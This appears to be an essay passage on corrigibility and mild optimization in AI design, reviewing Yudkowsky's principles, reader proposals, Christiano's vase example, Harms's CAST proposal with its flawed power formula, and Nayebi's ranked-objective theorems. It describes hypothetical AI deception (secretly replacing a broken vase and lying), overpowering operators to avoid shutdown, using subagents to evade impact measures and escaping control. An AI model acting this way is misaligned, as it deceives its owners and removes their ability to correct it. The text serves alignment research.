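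Yudkowsky did not say who sets the standard for an adequate solution. The operators could set it for the whole task, for example by deciding that a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron is as good as 99.99%. But the rule applies to every subtask, and there may be thousands. If a plan has 100 steps that must all work, and each has an independent 99% chance of working, the plan has only a 37% chance. To reach 95% for the whole plan, each step needs about 99.95%, and with 1,000 steps each needs about 99.995%. A modest standard for the task can therefore require very demanding standards for its parts. If the AI sets those standards itself, it can justify a hard search at every step.

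One of the readers' proposals was "satiability", which means that the AI can state before starting roughly how complete the task should be, and then shut down when it reaches that point. Operators could read this standard before the work began, but they would still have to judge whether it was sensible, and they would see only the standard for the whole task.

A self-described amateur suggested that an AI should look for the solution at the 90th percentile, which is very different from a solution with 90% of the highest possible utility. In Armstrong's widget factory, 90% of the maximum is still 9 × 10^59 widgets, which the AI can make only by taking over the world. Ranking solutions avoids that problem, but the amateur pointed out several others. Someone has to specify what the solution is ranked against and what counts as a different solution. The rule also fails if half of the solutions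 the AI thinks of involve killing everyone. Taylor's base distribution was meant to address these gaps.

The same reader's less familiar idea was to have the AI stop optimizing when its set of allowed solutions starts shrinking too fast. Suppose 1,000 plans have at least a 95% chance of success and 900 have at least 96%. Raising the standard from 95% to 96% rules out only 100 plans. If only 20 have at least 99%, the AI is moving into the sort of corner Yudkowsky warned about, and it should stop before it gets there. This rule would let the AI set a standard for each subtask without asking anyone. But it would need a way of counting plans, since an AI could turn one plan into a thousand by changing trivial details.

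Even with a good standard, the first adequate plan that an AI finds may be an extreme one, as with any satisficer. The pump example avoided this problem only by assuming that the AI comes across designs in random order. Yudkowsky's list relies on conservatism and low impact to handle such cases, but neither had a working definition.

Hard tasks are a bigger problem. Suppose only pump designs that score at least 5 are adequate. The first adequate design then scores 5.2 on average, and its pressure is 2.6 standard deviations above normal, which is worse than the pressure of the best of a million designs. The AI has followed the rule exactly but still chosen an extreme design, because no ordinary one was good enough. The list mentions designing the head of a machine that manipulates molecules, so Yudkowsky had difficult engineering in mind. Mildness protects best when many ordinary solutions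 would work, but a limited AI built in an emergency would probably face a task that people could not do in an ordinary way.

An AI may also fail to be mild as a whole even if each of its parts settles for an adequate result. Suppose 30 parts revise the same design in turn, and each accepts any version that is better than half of those the previous part would have accepted. No part looks for the best version, but the final design is in the top billionth of the original range. The limits that taskishness places on time and repetition would help if they applied to the whole system.

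Training could also undo the restrictions. One reader answered the challenge with a mock encyclopedia article that treats mild optimization as a way to make an agent search less effectively. It warns that when designers restrict one part of an AI, learning in another part may compensate, because an AI that acts more like a full agent may do better on simple measures of success. For example, if a mild planner keeps failing, the part that suggests plans could learn to suggest only excellent ones. The planner would then accept the first plan it saw, and the search would have moved to an unrestricted part of the AI.

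### What readers put on their own lists

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote a list of fifteen principles in about 40 minutes, and someone replied that it was the best so far. It included satisficing and a more unusual way to limit optimization, in which the AI loses some utility every time a bit flips inside the system. This penalty on reasoning could be tiny at first and then rise quickly.

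For example, suppose that each hour of reasoning halves the AI's chance of failure and that n hours cost n²/1000. Its score is then

1 − (1/2)^n − n²/1000.

The AI's score is 0.944 after five hours, 0.948 after six and 0.943 after seven, so it does best to stop after six. Its chance of success is then 98.4%, although a seventh hour would raise it to 99.2%. The penalty gives the AI a reason to stop that an ordinary maximizer lacks. But, as with the 2016 agenda's proposed penalty on intelligence, the AI is still maximizing something, and it could reduce its own reasoning by getting an outside computer to do the work.

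A reader noticed that Kulveit's penalty on computation also pushes the AI away from general reasoning and toward stored answers. The fastest way to reach a decision is to look it up in a table, which takes very little computation but works only for familiar inputs. The most general way is to simulate whatever produces the inputs, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The penalty might therefore make the AI safer, but also less able to do a task that nobody has done before.

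Kulveit also proposed an AI whose final goal is to stop existing and that could achieve this most simply by finishing its task. One reader objected that a strong AI might destroy the world so that nobody could rebuild the AI. Another compared the idea to a good teacher, who wants to become unnecessary but doesn't walk out on the first day of school. As with the pink car, a maximizer would always have one more possible rebuilder to guard against, whereas a mild AI might finish the work and switch off.

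Lauro Langosco's list had a group of principles headed "Non-maximizing". The AI should do something that gets the task done with a probability above, say, 99%, without trying to raise that probability further. When it asks people about their instructions, it should communicate reasonably well without trying to convey as much information as possible. If its job is to predict what a plan will do, it should not act to make its prediction come true. Langosco also wrote that the AI should not "optimize too hard", but admitted not knowing how to state this better.

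In one of Langosco's examples, an AI reads a probability textbook while working. The book contains Dutch book theorems, which show that agents who break certain rules of probability will accept sets of bets that are sure to lose them money. The AI might conclude that it ought to maximize expected value, but Langosco wanted it to carry on as before. This form of the reflective stability problem could affect a trained system, since the AI only needs to find an argument convincing. Langosco's list describes the behaviour he wanted but includes no method for producing it.

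Another reader distinguished design principles, which guide the people who build a system, from runtime targets, which the system itself tries to achieve. The reader's list consisted of design principles, some of which would be "actively dangerous to optimize for at runtime". It included using no more optimization, resources, modelling or computation than necessary, and the reader suggested quantilizing as a way to limit optimization. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but a powerful AI with the goal of using as few resources as possible could have a reason to shut down other people's factories so that it never has to compete for electricity.

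Yudkowsky warns against reducing impact as much as possible, which is an example of the same mistake. The distinction also explains why he stated mild optimization as a rule about how the AI searches. If "be mild" were one of the AI's goals, the AI could try to be as mild as possible, and nobody knows what that would involve.

Designers want such a system to fail early and visibly so that they can learn from each failure. The same reader warned that if they keep changing it until the errors stop, they may select a system that hides its errors. This selection by people is also optimization, and no limit on the AI's own search would prevent it. The reader expected that a system with all these principles would probably do nothing useful at first, but that its error messages would make its designers less confused over time.

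### Christiano's objection to writing a list

Christiano read the challenge and declined to write a list of corrigibility principles. He thought a list was at the wrong level of abstraction, both for building a corrigible system and for thinking about one. People usually want to know what makes a system corrigible, which might be how it was produced or how it operates. He could not see what anyone would do with a long list of aspects such as "shuts down when asked". He also expected the result of the contest to depend on taste.

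He offered a different way to think about the subject, using the example of an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. The ratings below are invented and reflect what the owner knows at the time.

| What the AI does | Owner's rating |
|---|---|
| Tells the owner about the vase | 8 |
| Clears up the pieces and doesn't mention it | 6 |
| Hides the pieces badly and lies about them | 2 |
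| Buys an identical vase and covers up the whole affair | 10 |

The ratings fall as the AI becomes less honest, then rise again once it deceives the owner so well that they notice nothing. Highly rated behaviour therefore falls into two groups, one honest and one deceptive, with badly rated behaviour in between. Christiano called the distinction "crisp" because it doesn't depend on where someone draws the line. He saw the same pattern in shutdown. An AI that tries to avoid being switched off and fails gets a bad rating, but the owner can't give it one if it has overpowered them.

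Readers questioned how far this would help. One asked whether the two groups would stay separate in the real world, where behaviour can vary in many ways at once. Christiano replied that he didn't think anyone could write down a space in which they were separate, and that if someone could, the problem would probably be solved. He still thought the two differed in kind, because the AI gets its high rating for a different reason in each.

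Another reply tried to fit the principles into this picture by treating a principle as something designers can build that makes the honest group harder to leave, makes the deceptive group harder to reach or less deadly, or blocks easy routes between them. Low impact, for example, often makes deception harder because an elaborate cover-up requires many changes to the world. A statement such as "a corrigible AI does not try to hypnotize you" would not qualify because, though it may be true, it does not tell anyone how to design such an AI.

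By this standard, mild optimization belongs on the list more than "shuts down when asked" does. An AI that maximizes its owner's ratings will replace the vase and lie, because that earns a 10 rather than an 8. An AI that needs only a 7 and considers honest behaviour first will own up and stop there, since it has no reason to go through the bad ratings to reach the higher one. But if it thinks of the cover-up first, it will accept that instead. The principle concerns how a system operates, as Christiano wanted, but does not explain how to build such a system.

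After the contest, the LessWrong contributor johnswentworth (2024) made a similar complaint in *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, writing that he had never seen a satisfying intuitive explanation of corrigibility and that the existing lists of requirements sounded scattered.

In the challenge, Yudkowsky said that, as far as he knew, he had invented all the principles except quantilization and myopia, which here means attending only to short-term effects. One reader doubted that he could have been the first to think of low impact, since it was so easy to propose. Yudkowsky had already played down the importance of being first, writing that ideas at that level had always seemed "cheap to me to propose, harder to solve before the world ends".

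The last item on Yudkowsky's own list is an alternative to having a list, an AI that understands corrigibility as a single idea well enough to invent the principles its designers forgot. Such an AI might work out for itself that it should not search too hard, or that surprising behaviour in the name of corrigibility would not help its operators. He called this deep and elegant, and much harder to pin down than everything else on the list. Nobody in the Basement of the World thinks it is a good idea to try this in an AI that they have to build quickly.

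## Corrigibility designs and developers' rules since 2023

In June 2024 Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, based a proposal on the last item on Yudkowsky's list, an AI that understands corrigibility as a single idea. He called the proposal "Corrigibility as Singular Target", or CAST, because he wants corrigibility to be the only goal developers train into an AI. Mild optimization and many other kinds of good behaviour should then follow from that goal, without developers having to define mild optimization or add it separately.

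### One aim and many habits

Harms (2024) writes in *0. CAST* that for most of his career he thought of corrigibility as a "grab-bag of properties". He came to see it as the simple "generator" behind obedience, conservatism, transparency, low impact and a willingness to be shut down and modified. His corrigible agent regards itself as a flawed tool and tries to keep its principal, the person or group in charge of it, able to fix its flaws and mistakes. Harms developed the proposal independently, and it does not represent MIRI's position.

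He wrote short stories about a fictional agent, Cora, and its principal, Prince, to show how one aim could produce so many habits. Cora returns a borrowed dictionary to its original place because leaving it elsewhere might have unexpected effects. It blows out a candle in an empty room because Prince can relight a candle but can't recover burnt wax.

In the story about mild optimization, Prince tells Cora to draw pictures of cats. After a while Cora realizes that a factory could produce many more, but it drops the idea because a factory built by mistake would be expensive and hard to undo, and Prince can easily ask for one later if he wants it. Cora then notices that it has been drawing for hours when Prince may have wanted only a few pictures, so it goes to ask him.

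Cora decides when to stop by comparing how easily Prince could correct each possible mistake. This method therefore needs neither the success threshold used in satisficing nor the base distribution of ordinary actions used in quantilizing. It favours restraint when doing too much is harder to undo than doing too little. But an AI that is shutting down a nuclear reactor may cause irreversible damage by stopping too soon, and the same comparison would then favour more effort.

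Harms applied a similar idea to the agent's own resources. The agent, Cora, finds that it could run on 80% of its current resources with no significant loss, or on 45% if it became slow and stupid. Minimizing resource use would mean choosing 45%. Cora cuts back only to 80%, because a stupid assistant would be less useful to Prince, and asks him whether that is the right balance.

Harms reviewed Yudkowsky's 2022 list and agreed that mild optimization was desirable, with almost nothing to add. He noted that Yudkowsky justified it mainly as a way to avoid large effects, and he wondered how it differed from conservatism. He was less sure about taskishness. Yudkowsky wanted every piece of the AI's work to have a limit, but Harms thought that an AI ordered to guard a tomb indefinitely could do so safely if it had the other properties.

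He also objected to Yudkowsky's plan for a separate checker that answers only yes or no. In his example, a planner designs a car whose on-board computer contains a dangerous AI. The planner doesn't account for long-term effects, and the checker has no access to the planner's reasoning, so neither detects the danger. A single system might have detected it, but combining the planner and checker would bring back the risk that the planner searches for the checker's mistakes.

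### An unlimited goal behind limited tasks

Harms acknowledged that being corrigible is a task without a natural limit. Under CAST, then, an agent is supposed to limit its smaller tasks because it is pursuing this open-ended one.

Harms argues in defence that an agent has little reason to carry a by-product to extremes. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI told to minimize its impact might cure a patient and then make sure the patient died. Harms found this idea alien to an agent that values low impact only because it makes mistakes easier to correct. Cora would have no reason to kill the patient, since doing so would not make any mistake easier to correct.

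That answer works well for low impact and also works for mildness, but the agent could still go to extremes in pursuing corrigibility itself. Two of Harms's stories show Cora starting to do this. In one, Cora keeps following Prince around while he tries to relax, because he can correct its flaws only if he pays attention to it. It leaves him in peace after he explains that rest will help him correct it well, but it keeps making itself noticeable and backs off in a particular setting only when he orders it to. In the other, Cora reasons that Prince would have more time to correct it if he weren't worried about poverty in the world, so it considers raising large amounts of money. It rejects trading and theft as too unpredictable and settles on research that Prince could use to become rich.

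Cora's own caution restrains it only in the second story, and a story can't show that caution would restrain a real system. One reader asked what would happen if, for some weird reason, killing the reader's parents made the AI more corrigible. An AI that maximized corrigibility would kill them for even a small gain. Harms doesn't intend his agent to reason like that, so mildness has to be part of how it pursues the goal as well as a consequence of the goal.

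CAST offers something new on delegation. When Prince orders Cora to build a computer-chip factory and suggests that it copy itself to speed up the work, Cora resists at first. It then tests each copy carefully, because a copy that Prince couldn't correct would take power away from him. Nothing in a satisficer's goal similarly stops it from building a maximizer. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues hoped to make mildness part of an AI's goal because agents usually preserve their goals. Corrigibility is Cora's goal, so it has the same advantage, but Cora's copies will be mild only if mildness follows from corrigibility.

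Another reader doubted that Harms had shown this, writing that the stories explained why each behaviour was useful but not why all the behaviours belonged to one concept. The objection matters more for CAST than for an ordinary list, because a designer with a list can add whatever is missing, while Harms thinks it dangerous to train an AI for anything besides corrigibility.

### The case against a second goal

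An AI would resist changes to most goals it could have. In one of Harms's examples, an AI cares 60% about paperclips and 40% about staples. It may decide to make only paperclips, but it won't remove its interest in staples, since staples might turn out to be easier to get. Human values are complicated, so an AI trained to be ethical would probably learn a slightly wrong version and then defend it. A corrigible AI would let its principal change it, so Harms hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help its makers remove its remaining flaws, like a marble rolling to the bottom of a basin.

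If Harms is right, training an AI to value mildness for its own sake could be a mistake, because the AI might defend a faulty idea of mildness against the people trying to correct it. Yudkowsky's version of mildness largely avoids this problem because it is a rule about how the AI searches, not something the AI values. Harms describes CAST as a target that suits many methods of building AI, so designers could combine it with Yudkowsky's rule.

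He also gives a numerical case in which corrigibility calls for more restraint than serving someone's preferences would. An action is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and −100 if it goes irreversibly wrong, and it has a 40% chance of going wrong. The AI has to decide at once and can't ask. The expected value is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20,

which is better than the 0 it would get by doing nothing. An AI that wants to satisfy the principal's preferences goes ahead. Harms's corrigible agent does nothing unless it already has orders to act, and may reject the action without calculating its value. Capping the utility at 100 would make no difference here, because the restraint comes from refusing to take an unapproved and irreversible risk.

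The strongest counterargument Harms knew of came from Yudkowsky, who thinks that training an AI to be competent pushes it away from corrigibility, because an effective agent learns to protect its plans and its mind from interference. Yudkowsky compared teaching it to make an exception for its operators to training a system on arithmetic and then getting it to answer 555 when someone adds 222 and 222. The system might comply on familiar problems and revert on new ones. Harms did not know whether this pressure would outweigh the pull of the basin, and he knew of no published experiment that had demonstrated it. A similar pressure probably acts on mildness, since an agent rewarded for finishing difficult tasks has many chances to learn that persistence works.

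Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, restated the proposal for foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. Such a model's overriding objective would be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. According to the introduction to an interview with Harms that Wilbin published, essentially no empirical work had followed by October 2025, with no benchmark, training run or paper testing the idea. It is therefore unknown whether a model trained only to be corrigible would stop after a few cats.

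### A formula that rewarded ruin

Harms also tried to define corrigibility mathematically. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) summarizes his equation as empowerment multiplied by low impact. The equation has no separate term for mildness. Harms had warned readers about the mathematics from the start, and in November 2025 he announced that it contained a disastrous error.

The error is in the part that measures a person's power. Roughly, it asks how much better things go by some set of values when the person acts on those values than when they act on others. Let f(v′, v) be the outcome the AI brings about when the person really holds values v′ but acts as though they held v. Harms's simplified formula is

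power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))],

where v and v′ are independent draws from a range of possible human values.

Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong drink 0, and a ruined world −10. An obedient AI always serves the drink the person asks for. A ruinous AI serves the requested drink only if the person really wants the other one, and otherwise ruins the world. The formula gives them the following scores.

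| Values drawn | Probability | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| v and v′ differ | 0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

When v and v′ are the same, the formula subtracts a number from itself, so ruining the world doesn't lower the AI's score. When they differ, the ruin appears only in the second term, which is subtracted, so it counts as a gain. Real people usually ask for what they want, so the ruinous AI would nearly always ruin the world.

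Multiplying by low impact may not prevent this. In the example, ruin still scores higher unless its low-impact factor is less than an eleventh of the obedient AI's. The formula also gives higher scores to worse outcomes, so a ruined world worth −1,000 would score 500.5 instead of 5.5.

A mild optimizer would have done a little better despite the mistake. If it needed a score of only 0.4, it could serve the tea and stop, with no reason to seek the higher score for ruin. But ruin also passes that threshold, so the outcome would depend on which plan it considered first.

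The obvious repair is to drop the second term, which gives the obedient AI a score of 1 and the ruinous one −4.5. Harms saw a new problem with this version. An AI that received an ambiguous order would score well by serving whatever most sets of values have in common. Most of them would favour more power, so the AI might gather power until the person made their wishes clear. He abandoned the formula except as a cautionary tale. As far as he knew, no other researcher at MIRI had checked it seriously, and he found the error only while working on a toy problem for someone else.

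Harms also lost some confidence in the basin, because two AIs can behave about as corrigibly as each other but have very different internal structures. The last step to full corrigibility might therefore require building a new kind of system rather than making small corrections.

Harms also worried about testing. A mechanic can replace parts until an engine stops making a strange noise, but only driving the car will show whether the fault is gone. With a very powerful AI, that test drive might be an irreversible catastrophe. Training an AI to be mild has the same problem, because developers can correct every excess they see and then have no sign of whether the tendency remains. Harms still thought CAST was the least doomed way to build AGI, but he thought waiting was almost certainly wiser.

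### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, took nearly the opposite approach. He kept five objectives separate and ranked them so that success at a task could never compensate for a safety failure. He presented this as the first implementable corrigibility framework with proofs.

| Rank | Objective | What earns the best score |
|---|---|---|
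| 1 | Deference | Waiting for a person's approval before acting |
| 2 | Access to the off switch | Leaving the chance that the switch works unchanged |
| 3 | Truthfulness | Making only true statements |
| 4 | Low impact | Leaving a set of other measures of the world unchanged |
| 5 | The task | Doing the task as well as possible |

Nayebi proved that an agent that maximizes a single reward without such a structure can't meet the usual conditions for corrigibility in every environment. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings or on an AI's judgments under a set of written principles. In Nayebi's account, both methods combine all the rules into one learned score, so a large enough gain in helpfulness may outweigh a breach of a safety rule.

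His agent also adds its scores together, but the weights keep them in order. The total is

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

Suppose the weights are 100, 50, 40, 30 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. Lying changes the truthfulness score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 80. An impact penalty of 0.1 lowers it by 3. Success at the task can't make up for either loss, because going from the worst possible result to the best adds only 2 points.

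However, a penalty of 0.05 subtracts only 1.5, which a big enough success could outweigh. Before setting the weights, designers therefore have to decide how small an impact still matters. As with earlier impact measures, they also have to choose which features of the world the impact score covers.

#### What "bounded" means

Nayebi describes the task reward as bounded, meaning that it has a maximum size, so the four safety objectives can always outweigh it. This bound doesn't make the optimization mild. The utility function for the single pink car is also bounded, and a maximizer with that function still looks for a slightly better chance of success.

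The main theorem covers one round of a game in which the AI can act, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. Under the best policy, the AI always waits, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and keeps the impact penalty at zero, and it maximizes its task score subject to these conditions. Nayebi took the requirement to maximize from the 2015 MIRI paper on corrigibility, whose final condition is that the agent should otherwise behave as a normal maximizer. The design therefore rules out mild optimization, since an agent that stopped at a good enough result would break this condition.

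The agent also reduces its impact as much as it can, which Yudkowsky had warned against. This is harmless in a game with three moves, but an agent with many possible plans could look for one that changes the world drastically without affecting the chosen measures. Nayebi's impact score extends Turner's attainable utility preservation, and Armstrong showed how an agent can use a subagent to get around that method.

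Nayebi requires each subagent to inherit all five objectives exactly. This goes further than most earlier proposals, but the subagents also inherit the instruction to maximize. The rule must also cover everything the agent might build. A self-copying paint machine may have no objectives to inherit, so designers would have to classify it as a subagent or catch it through the impact score.

Most of the restraint would have to come from the person who approves each action. If the AI proposes machines that copy themselves, the person can refuse. That requires them to understand the proposal, and one of the theorems assumes that they always switch the AI off when, given the information they have, acting would be worse than stopping. Approval also takes time. Yudkowsky had objected to learned impact measures because they would raise more questions than people could answer, and Nayebi's agent asks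 about everything it does.

#### How much error the theorems allow

Real systems would have to learn the five scores from data, so Nayebi extended the result to scores with errors. With the weights above, and 0.1 as the smallest impact that matters, his bound on the probability of a safety failure in one round is about 1.03 times the total error, in which errors in the learned score count four times. To keep the probability below 1%, the learned total can be wrong by no more than about 0.0024, on a scale from −221 to 141.

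Nayebi's theorems assume that this limit on error holds in every possible situation, although his abstract refers to the mean squared error, which is an average. A learned score can be very accurate on average but badly wrong in a few strange cases, which a powerful optimizer tends to find.

The result for longer tasks has a condition that makes it hard to apply. It uses a discount factor γ, which is how much the agent values a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. The theorem requires each safety margin to be larger than

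2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ),

where B is the largest task score. The margin for low impact is always less than α₄, and the sum in brackets is always more than four times α₄. It follows that γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9. An agent like that gives a result nine rounds away less than one part in 387 million of the weight it gives to an immediate one. With the weights in the example, γ has to be even lower, at about 0.002.

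So the theorem covers only agents that care almost entirely about the present round. Such agents would seldom take over a paint factory to protect a car next year, but they would also be poor at curing a disease. Nayebi lists larger gaps between the weights as a way to handle agents that look further ahead, but larger gaps can't remove this limit, because raising the weights also raises the sum in brackets.

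Two other guarantees for longer tasks are weak. The first limits the probability that people's loss of control, which Nayebi scores from 0 to 1, ever exceeds a chosen level. For a level of 0.9 over 100 rounds, the limit is 99.6%, which rules out very little. The second, that people benefit overall, requires the worst safe round to be as good for them as the best possible round. Even then, as the theorem is stated, it holds only if the agent makes no errors.

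Nayebi also proved that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever become unsafe. His proof uses an agent that does something forbidden only if a certain computer program eventually stops. A perfect safety test could then determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The same construction works for an agent that is mild until the program stops and maximizes afterwards, so no test would let an AI determine, for every possible successor, whether that successor will stay mild forever. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, and Nayebi showed that this can be done without revealing private data.

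He suggests ways to estimate each score in current language models, such as measuring deference by the probability that a model assigns to stopping. He says the methods for honesty and impact work in conversations of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words). Agents that use tools for several hours would need much richer data and have many more opportunities to overdo a task.

### Mildness in the later designs

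The table sets both proposals beside the properties that MIRI's writers wanted in 2016.

| Property | Harms | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|
| Limited task | Follows from corrigibility, which has no limit itself | The reward has a maximum size, but the effort does not |
| Low impact | Follows from corrigibility | Fourth-ranked objective |
| Conservatism | Follows from corrigibility | No objective of its own |
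| Mild optimization | Follows from corrigibility | Absent, since the agent maximizes its task score |
| Safe successors | The agent tests its copies | The copies inherit all five objectives |

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the problem to requests to shut down, setting aside honesty and the repair and preservation of safety measures. It requires that, in specified circumstances, an agent should not try to prevent such requests. Unlike the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the problem, this requirement lets the agent encourage people to shut it down, which might be desirable if the agent's actions would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

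The narrower problem of making an AI accept shutdown may be easier to solve, but mildness would still serve a separate purpose. An AI could accept every request to stop and still do enormous damage before anyone made one. One reason for mild AI in the 2016 agenda was to give operators time to notice a mistake, and an off switch that the AI never resists is most useful if they have that time.

### Rules as goals and rules as instructions

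Harms thought the leading AI companies were pursuing the wrong goal. In 2024 he described models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 as products of a mixture of criteria centred on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. None of these directly limits how hard a model should work at a task. Honesty and harmlessness exclude some methods, but a model can nearly always be slightly more helpful by doing more. Harms feared that a much more capable system with such goals might come to see escaping human control as the right thing to do, because it could then help more.

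He would have companies treat most rules as instructions. The company, or a group it appointed, would be the principal, and members of the public would be users whom the AI had orders to help. A rule against copying protected work would be one of the principal's orders. If developers instead trained the rule in as a basic goal, the AI might keep following it even after the company found it badly worded.

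A rule against exceeding the agreed scope of a job could be either an instruction or a trained goal. An instruction would be easy to revise, and the AI could ask the principal about doubtful cases. But it would work only if the principal remembered to give it and the AI obeyed. A trained goal would apply even when nobody mentioned it, but mistakes in it would be harder to correct.

Treating rules as instructions also gives the principal great power. Harms accepts that a purely corrigible AI would build a biological weapon if its principal insisted, though it would first check repeatedly that they understood the consequences. He thinks misuse is probably the greatest flaw of his approach, and would trust such an AI only to a small group chosen for wisdom and stability. The AI must also be able to recognize its principal. When Harms was writing in 2024, ChatGPT did not ask for proof from a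 user who claimed to be Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

His main fear was that a company would adopt CAST and stop too early. In the failure he imagined, each new model seems corrigible after its initial training, and the company releases it without trouble because it is too weak to do much harm. The company handles a far more capable model the same way. That model is only superficially corrigible, and its corrigibility breaks down when it meets unfamiliar situations and hostile users. Taylor and colleagues had made a similar point about mildness in 2016, noting that many systems were mild only because they were weak.

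One reader who reviewed *0. CAST* favourably pointed to a different source of restraint, an approach associated with the researcher Eric Drexler in which each AI gets a very limited goal and corrigibility may follow as a side effect. The reader saw hints of this in software development, where teams of Claude models each did fairly simple tasks instead of one model doing everything. This is closer to taskishness than to mildness, because it limits what each model has to do, not how hard it tries. The reader added that people would still be tempted to give AI systems less limited goals.
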